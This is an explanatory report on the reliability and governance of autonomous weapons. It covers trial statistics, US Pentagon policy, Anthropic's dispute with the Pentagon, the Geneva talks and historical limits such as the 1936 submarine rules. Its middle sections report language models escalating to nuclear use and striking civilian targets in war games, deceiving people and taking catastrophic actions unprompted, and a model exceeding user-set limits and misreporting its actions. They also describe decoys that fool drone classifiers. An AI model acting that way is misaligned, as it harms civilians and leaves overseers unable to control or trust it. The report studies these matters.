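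These experiments used ordinary vehicle detectors, and paint would be less likely to fool a weapon that also senses heat or uses radar. Hiding a tank makes the attacker miss a target but doesn't kill a civilian. Tricking a drone into attacking something it should have left alone is more dangerous. The enemy doesn't need neural networks for that, and may only have to mix military trucks with civilian ones of the same model.

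A pattern that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software. People can share a mistake too, and inflatable tanks have fooled experienced officers. But two soldiers looking at the same vehicle have different eyes and training. An army could get some of that variety by buying drone software from several companies, though it would then have to test each product.

### How many clean trials it takes

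Suppose a weapon's true error rate is *p* and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers see none, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any error rate that would have made that result less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small error rates, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

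The rule is harsh on small trials. The Ukrainian unit that tried out the TFL-1 guidance module hit with all of its first 10 launches, but a true failure rate as high as 26 percent would fit that record. (For so few trials, 3/n is a little too high, and the figure comes from the full equation.) The fictional commander's break-even rates need far more trials:

| Situation | Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
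|---|---|---|
| Jamming blocks 40 of 100 checks | 3.1% | about 95 |
| Links intact, a wrong strike costs 20 | 0.95% | about 315 |
| Links intact, a wrong strike costs 100 | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Links intact, a wrong strike may start a war | 0.002% | about 150,000 |

If the weapon makes a single error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and ruling out an error rate of 0.95 percent takes roughly 500 trials. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, well inside the limit, would get through 315 trials without an error only about a fifth of the time, so its makers would need a much better weapon or a much longer test to pass reliably.

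Each result also applies only to the conditions tested. If the army expects to fight in four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, by day and by night, it has 24 sets of conditions and needs about 7,560 error-free trials to rule out an error rate of 0.95 percent in each. If it spreads 315 trials evenly across the 24 sets, each gets about 13. A weapon that is wrong a tenth of the time in fog at night would then have about a one in four chance of making no errors in those 13 trials.

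The trials must also be independent, which is hard to arrange when every copy shares the same software. If a flaw misleads the whole fleet in one operation out of a hundred, testers who record 315 strikes during three operations have a 97 percent chance of never seeing it. To rule out a flaw that common, they would need about 300 separate operations. A trial also counts only if the weapon has a chance to go wrong, so testers can't learn whether a drone would hit a bus by mistake on a range that has no buses.

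Testers can run the software on recorded or simulated video for almost nothing per scene. This is a good way to find errors, and engineers can repeat the whole test overnight. But simulated scenes contain only the variation that somebody programmed, and neither kind of video changes in response to what the drone does.

An adaptive enemy weakens the result more seriously, because the bound assumes that future engagements will resemble the trials. Suppose the classifier fails when trucks park in a certain arrangement, which occurs in one scene out of 10,000. The testers will almost certainly miss this. If the enemy discovers it, they may soon arrange every truck park that way, and the average error rate from the trials won't predict the error rate on those scenes.

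Engineers can respond with an update, but 315 clean trials of the old version don't prove that the new one is as good. Repeating them for all 24 sets of conditions after each monthly update would take about 90,000 clean trials a year, and the Pentagon has cut the staff of its independent test office. In practice, an army would repeat only the tests that the update seemed likely to affect. It must then choose between thoroughly tested software and a newer version adapted to the enemy's latest tactics. Ukraine's experience suggests that an army under pressure will often choose the newer version.

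### Language models in simulated wars

Large language models have the broadest abilities of any AI systems, and armies would use them mainly to advise commanders. Horowitz told Schneider that a weapon fighting by itself generally has no data link, so a model that runs only in a distant data centre can't control it. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said such models aren't ready for autonomous weapons. War games with language models therefore test judgment about when to use force, which is the part of a lethal decision that an image classifier doesn't handle.

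Research on this question grew quickly after Rivera and colleagues (2024) published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented nations. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early on. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most models occasionally chose violent or even nuclear ones.

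In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action before seeing the other's choices. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

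The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and never chose any of the eight actions that conceded something. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less drastic action, a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, but a rule that imitates accidents by occasionally making an action more drastic turned it into all-out war.

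The most useful result for judging reliability is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. With one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. A tester who had tried only the open-ended scenarios would have called the model cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

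*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, points to less nuclear use. It tested eight models from American and Chinese companies on 151 scenarios, varying the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but chose actual use in less than 2 percent.

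Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent arises because the first figure is per choice and the second is per game. Games in Payne's study averaged about 31 choices, counting both players. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one such choice. To reach 95 percent, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 percent. The rest probably comes from differences in the models and the task. Payne's players were trying to win against an opponent who was also escalating, while the models in the other study answered one multiple-choice question at a time.

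Jensen and colleagues also measured whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, which matters in weapons testing. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. In 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. The researchers had left some randomness in the models' output. An army could reduce it, which would make the advice more consistent but no better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

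The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they picked a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea and about 10 percent of the time for the United States. This difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, which is harder to justify.

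The experiment most relevant to the law of armed conflict is Drinkall (2025), *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. Three models, all now old, each played 30 simulated conflicts. LLaMA-3.1 ordered at least one strike on a purely civilian target in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. For attacks on civilian sites and on sites with both civilian and military uses, the average estimated death toll rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

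Drinkall warns that the list of available actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of the 30 were attacks. Five of those were strikes on places such as a hospital or a refugee camp, options that no lawful planning system would offer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models didn't reliably reject an unlawful option, but it provides little evidence that they would have suggested one unprompted.

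The evidence so far doesn't show that better models make fewer bad choices. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 models faced conflicts between being helpful, harmless and honest. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey of research on language models, they found that models could take catastrophic actions and deceive people without being told to, and that stronger reasoning often increased these risks.

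Few of these studies include people, so it is hard to say whether the models did worse than a human would. A 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues did, comparing models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But the experts were also playing a game, and no one knows how closely their choices match what they would do in a real crisis.

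A simulation can show that a model is able to make a terrible choice, and that a deadline or a change of language can alter its choice, but it can't measure how often a weapon would err in the field. The models in these studies read short descriptions of a crisis. They didn't have to find a vehicle in poor video, and nobody had adapted them for military work or placed them under a chain of command. The results apply most directly to headquarters software that suggests courses of action, and even there the harm depends on whether an officer accepts the suggestion.

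### Skill and staying within orders

A weapon that never misidentifies a target can still be unreliable if it exceeds its orders whenever that would help it finish the job.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model for office work and programming, not a weapon. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, internal tests found that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could carry on without asking for permission and was less reliable in explaining what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

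The reason may apply to other systems too. OpenAI had also reduced the model's tendency to stop before finishing a task. Jain told the *Journal* that it is difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A model working on a task may have trouble telling an obstacle it should overcome from a limit it should respect. Designers who rewarded a drone for hitting tanks would face a similar problem if a tank drove out of the permitted area.

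But greater capability doesn't always make this worse. OpenAI says that the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite in simulated tests, where GPT-6 Astra took serious unauthorised actions in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent. The institute tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards and said that they may have behaved differently because they could tell the situation wasn't real. OpenAI, meanwhile, was assessing its own product. These conflicting results are a good reason not to trust either ranking far outside the conditions that produced it.

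This evidence applies only partly to weapons. The classifier in a loitering munition doesn't plan or look for ways round an obstacle. Engineers can also enforce some limits with a separate, simple program, such as one that disarms the warhead whenever the munition leaves a set area. The classifier's sophistication doesn't affect these limits. But this works only for limits that engineers can define precisely, and recognising a surrender still depends on perception.

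### Machines compared with people

Few soldiers could complete 315 trials without an error, and no army requires them to. Horowitz told Schneider that autonomous weapons will be ready when they are at least as good as existing ones. If drone pilots attack the wrong target 3 percent of the time, about 100 trials without an error would show that a machine does no worse in the same conditions. This standard is much easier to meet than 315 trials, and a stricter one could lead to more civilian deaths if the machine is better than the pilots.

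Machines already outperform people against sharply defined targets. No person can identify a radar from its pulses or stop a rocket in 300 milliseconds, and tracking software in Ukraine follows vehicles that most pilots would lose. A narrow classifier is also easier to test than a language model. Horowitz gives the example of a munition that looks for one type of Russian tank. It only has to determine whether each image shows that tank, and engineers can test this thousands of times.

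The most impressive demonstrations have been in aerial combat. In August 2020, a program by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The program received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. In 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force had AI software fly a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could take over, in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16.

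These trials show that software can handle a fast aircraft close to another one, a task that takes people years to learn. They didn't test whether it can tell whom to attack, because the only other aircraft in the fight was the opponent. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even 21 flawless flights would be consistent with a failure rate of 13 percent per flight. Engineers also changed a total of more than 100,000 lines of the software between flights, so the flights didn't all test the same system.

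The comparison with people also depends on what the machine replaces. An artillery shell fired at a map reference cannot identify what it hits, so a drone that attacks only what looks like a tank may spare civilians even if it is wrong one time in twenty. The same drone could be worse than a pilot who watches the target by video until impact. If the commander has a working communications link, a person can use the same software, and the machine acting alone must then do better than the two together.

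Greater capability therefore reduces error where it matters for some targets, but this is unproven for the rest. Software is reliable enough to attack incoming missiles and radars by itself where few other things resemble them and few people are nearby. Better perception is extending this to military vehicles on roads that civilians have left. Nobody has published trials nearly large enough to show that software is reliable in crowded places against an enemy who studies it. It may be reliable there, but a commander who drops the human check in a town would be relying on average performance measured elsewhere. The language models that reason best about a crisis have so far provided no better reason for confidence.

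## Whether the limits hold under military pressure

Governments made most of their rules on autonomous weapons when few machines could have done much more without a person, so the rules limited military capability very little. As machines improve, always requiring a human check becomes a greater military disadvantage, as in the fictional jamming example. A government can keep the rule and accept that disadvantage, or it can repeal the rule, waive it in urgent cases, read it more loosely, or stop funding the people who enforce it. A cut in funding is the easiest to miss because the wording of the rule stays the same.

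### The directive since 2012

The first version of Directive 3000.09, dated 21 November 2012, defined autonomous weapons, as reported at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, almost exactly as the 2023 text does. The revision changed "human operator" to "operator", which made little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core of the policy stayed the same.

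The requirement of human judgment therefore remained in place through a decade in which software became able to recognise vehicles in video. It was easy to keep because it rules out no type of weapon. No senior review is publicly known, but someone may still have proposed a weapon that needed one, since, as Breaking Defense pointed out, it could have received a waiver instead.

Congress has since made it harder to waive the review quietly. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on these waivers in the defence act for 2026. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. No waiver is publicly known, but the committees don't have to publish the notices, so one could exist without the public knowing.

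Pressure to move faster grew in 2026. In January, Hegseth issued a memo that would make the Pentagon "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". In the memo, he also told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that he said in a speech at SpaceX the same month that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

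On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive updated in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. His accusation against competitors is the argument from rivalry, which now appears in an official order.

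Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes his concern that American troops could come under fire from their own side's weapons. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) adds that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing a friendly-fire incident, since this could lead an ally to restrict American bases or overflights. His argument gives a purely military reason to keep the rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured a narrower change, updating the definitions without overhauling them.

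NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. Officials may disagree about how far to loosen the directive, or they may just be slow. Annual reviews are due to follow, so any limit that survives the first rewrite could be up for revision again a year later.

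### Weakening a rule without rewriting it

Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons changed the incentives of the people who approve them but not the rules for using them in operations. According to ExecutiveGov, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an office hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

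Most of this procedure is reasonable for weapons that shoot at drones, where slow approval can leave a base undefended. It would do more harm if the Pentagon extended it to weapons that hunt for vehicles. A reviewer who doubted such a weapon would have to defend those doubts in writing to superiors who want it in the field, but could approve it without a written defense.

The best outside evidence on how the Pentagon follows its own guidance comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In a review published on 14 October 2026, the GAO compared ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects with six tenets of "responsible AI" from a 2021 memo. The tenets stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The ten projects include software that identifies targets, processes surveillance data and helps with tactical decisions.

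Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, KJZZ reports. But four of the ten officials who answered the GAO's survey said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in the field.

That figure of six is the least worrying, because a team that finds no risks in a targeting program probably hasn't looked for any. The four with unaligned requirements matter more, since engineers build to the requirements and testers check against them. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. Even if the GAO had picked the projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

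None of these officials broke a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, which carries less weight than a department instruction. From 2023, the office that teaches the tenets could hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage but had not carried it out by 22 October.

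Independent testing has lost more. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. The department's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive's testing requirements still apply, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a system must be tested again if its operation changes, for example through machine learning. More capable software therefore increases the need for testers while the Pentagon is reducing their number.

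### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced that he wanted a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. He called the effort to create it Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November gives the project's leaders until 7 January 2027 to settle on a proposed commander and sets 1 October 2027 as the target for the command's initial capability.

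Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires a law. But lawyers writing in the National Law Review think the president can create one under existing authority if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as he did with Space Command in 2019, although the Senate would have to confirm the commander. They agree that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Under the memo, if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

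These plans leave open whether people or machines will choose targets. "Autonomous" in the command's name covers various uncrewed machines, including many that a person will steer. The Army's instructions, issued a day after Hegseth's speech, call for "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. Fires are artillery, rockets and missiles, and the phrase could equally mean a launcher that loads and aims itself on a human order or one that chooses its own targets.

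The command could still change lethal decisions indirectly. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration has asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production. If the military buys drones faster than it trains people to supervise them, each operator will have less time for each target. The Army also plans to expand its career fields for uncrewed systems, which would help. The administration may not get the drone money, because it is part of a $350 billion request for which the House has so far allowed only $60 billion.

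### Human judgment in the defence bill

Congress could turn the directive's standard into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to let commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A law would be harder to loosen than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

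The draft is also more specific than the directive about what "appropriate" means. According to the Arms Control Association, human operators must be able to supervise the system and receive enough data to monitor it, and there must be a way to intervene or end an engagement. The system must allow manual control if something fails and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses, which could eventually provide the combat error rates that outsiders lack.

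A strict reading of the requirement for intervention would rule out a drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut its link. The drone might still be allowed if an automatic shutdown after half an hour counted as a way to end the engagement. Which reading applied would depend on the final wording and the Pentagon's lawyers. The committee doesn't seem to have wanted a strict reading in every case, since in the same draft it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

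The bill had not become law by early December. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, explains that Democrats blocked it because they opposed the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, mostly along party lines. Neither vote is a good measure of support for the rules on autonomous weapons.

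Staff from the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise in late November, Defense Daily reported in *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The new command's place in the final text also looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

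Expiry might only delay the rules. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The committee took most of its text on autonomous weapons from a bill that Reed and Senator Chris Coons introduced. Republicans on the committee accepted that text in June, so a legal standard has support in both parties, at least while it remains flexible.

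### Anthropic's conditional refusal

Companies that supply AI can set their own limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over its terms. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

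Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits in a statement on 26 February 2026. He opposed mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary guardrails didn't exist yet. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, thought fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the AI systems more reliable.

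A perfect model would remove most of Anthropic's objection to weapons but would not weaken its objection to surveillance. The company's refusal is therefore a poor example of the rules view, although news reports often treated it as a moral limit. It fits the capability view better, because the company was prepared to accept more independence for machines once they were good enough.

The refusal could still last a long time. Amodei's statement set no error rate or test for a model to meet, so Anthropic and the Pentagon could disagree about the evidence even if they agreed on the principle. Testing a model for use in crowded places would take thousands of trials. Better models may also fail in new ways, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra became more skilled but worse at staying within its permitted scope. The missing guardrails also depend partly on law and training, which a better model would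 not provide.

The Pentagon did not wait for the models to improve. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let it bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found it to be "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements, as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports.
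- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, in a decision that ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) covered.

The appeals court accepted the government's finding that Anthropic could manipulate its software. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's version of Claude after deployment. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. Nearly every company that supplies an AI model trains it and can update it, so the same reasoning could apply to other suppliers in a dispute with the Pentagon.

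On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The government opposed the request on 18 November because it sees no broadly significant legal question in the case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

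Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions would be much wider than the two Anthropic has defended in public, but Michael was paraphrasing the terms. The military also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so the restrictions can't have stopped every wartime use.

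Pentagon officials could have demanded access for all lawful purposes simply because they didn't want a supplier to decide what the military may do, so none of this establishes that they wanted Claude to choose targets alone. Their position is defensible in a democracy, where voters can remove a president but not a software company's managers. But it leaves the limits to the Pentagon's own rules, which are being revised.

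Trump's June memorandum makes such refusals more costly for other companies too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their products. A company's limit also works only while the Pentagon can't easily buy a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic has kept its limit at considerable cost, but the Pentagon can switch suppliers.

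### The conference in Geneva

A treaty could bind every army that joined, and would reduce each army's fear that its rivals were about to drop their human checks. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop an international instrument over the next two years.

Governments did not agree on what kind of instrument the group of government experts will draft. According to A News, the group can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted governments to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because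 the experts can now write rules but governments have not promised to obey them.

Most governments want more than this. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Austria, Mexico and Brazil have long argued for a binding treaty, while Russia, India and the United States have argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States has hardened its position, voting for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but joining the few states that voted against one in 2025.

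China's position is less clear. It has said for years that it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its proposed definition covers only weapons that have several features at once, including that nobody can stop them after activation and that they can't distinguish between targets. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could sign a treaty with that definition and give up almost nothing.

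The convention works by consensus, so the 163 states can't outvote the few that object. They could write a treaty outside it, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The countries most able to build autonomous weapons would probably stay out of a similar agreement, at least at first.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

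On 20 November, while the diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping on human involvement in military AI. The two leaders had just met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving three versions of it in one interview:

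| What Bessent said | What it would cover if taken literally |
|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | Every target, and even a ship's gun in automatic mode |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Depends on what counts as "major" |
| "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the order that starts an operation |

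When a general orders an offensive, a human is involved in launching it, even if drones then choose every truck and soldier they attack. The narrowest version would therefore allow nearly everything people mean by autonomous weapons. Bessent did not define "major", and he gave no way for either side to check what the other does. He also said the understanding would not affect the competition between the two countries.

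The agreement could still be useful. Two governments that agree on a principle can later argue about its details, and an officer who wants to keep people in charge can point to what the president promised. But neither army has to change anything it does today to comply.

### Pledges about nuclear launch

The clearest international commitments concern nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in its 2022 promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should control those decisions. Russia took part in neither statement.

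The Senate committee's draft would give the American pledge legal force by prohibiting AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. An AI system that chose the targets and advised the president during a crisis could in practice have considerable authority over the decision, even if a human formally made it.

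These pledges are easy to keep in peacetime. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours after an attack, so it gains little by letting a machine launch within seconds. The Soviet Union faced a harder choice in the 1980s, when it feared that an American strike could kill its leaders within minutes. By the accounts of former Soviet officials, planners considered a fully automatic system for retaliation and rejected it. The one they built, called Perimeter, left the final launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. It is encouraging that the planners kept people in the decision under this pressure. But they knew how unreliable their sensors and computers were, and a government with better ones might choose differently.

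### Submarines in 1941

No great war has tested these rules on weapons comparable to modern autonomous ones, but war has tested earlier rules on weapons such as the submarine. A protocol signed in London in 1936 required submarines to follow the same law as surface ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was close enough. The United States, Britain, Germany and Japan all accepted the rule.

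Obeying the rule was dangerous for a submarine. It had to surface, where a merchant ship with a hidden gun could sink it, and the ship could radio for aircraft. A submarine also had no room for the merchant ship's crew. The United States had stronger reasons than most countries to respect the rule, because it had gone to war with Germany in 1917 partly over German submarines sinking ships without warning.

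The United States abandoned the rule restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, when the chief of naval operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American submarines sank more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships during the war. The Nuremberg tribunal later did not base the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the US Navy fought the same way.

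A binding treaty, a long national tradition and widespread agreement had not been enough to preserve the rule. The United States had also followed it without difficulty until 1941, but it had not been fighting a naval war, so its record was useless for predicting what it would do in one. A navy needed only a radio message to change how its submarines fought. An army that has promised not to use its drones' autonomous mode could abandon that limit just as easily.

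### Blinding lasers in 1995

A more successful limit came from the convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. The US cancelled its laser, and no army is known to have used such a weapon on any scale since.

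Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite this success, because governments acted before the weapon spread. But those governments gave up very little, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person instead. The protocol still allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or damage sensors, even if they blind someone by accident. Generals also had a reason to support it, because they didn't want their own troops blinded.

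Autonomous weapons have no such easy substitute where jamming is heavy. An army that gave up drones able to search by themselves might have to abandon some attacks, as in the fictional example, or risk more soldiers to carry them out. In that setting, autonomous weapons resemble submarines more than blinding lasers. They are more like lasers for a force with reliable links and plenty of operators, because a person can approve each target with little military disadvantage.

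The ICRC has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A navy could easily accept it, since its targets are ships, aircraft and missiles. Ukraine and Russia could not if they came to depend on drones that hunt infantry beyond the reach of a radio link. States with little need for such weapons might therefore support a treaty, then withdraw their support when their needs change. Similarly, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they consider the Russian threat more serious than when they joined.

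### Which limits have faced a real test

A limit that has lasted for years may be strong, or it may never have stopped a military from doing something it wanted to do. Comparing each limit with the military pressure against it helps to distinguish the two cases.

| Limit | Pressure to drop it so far | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" human judgment in US policy | Low, since it excludes no type of weapon | Kept since 2012, but under revision |
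| Senior review of new US autonomous weapons | Unknown, because no case is public | In force, with notice of waivers to Congress |
| Responsible AI tenets | Moderate: they take staff and time | Teams follow them unevenly |
| Independent testing of US weapons | Moderate: it costs money and delays fielding | Still required, with fewer people to do it |
| Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons | High for the company | Kept, but conditional on reliability |
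| Human control of nuclear launch | Low in peacetime | Kept, but no crisis has tested it with capable AI |
| The Trump-Xi understanding | None yet | Undefined |
| Ban on blinding lasers | Low | Kept since 1995 |
| Submarine rules of 1936 | High in wartime | Abandoned by the US in 1941 |

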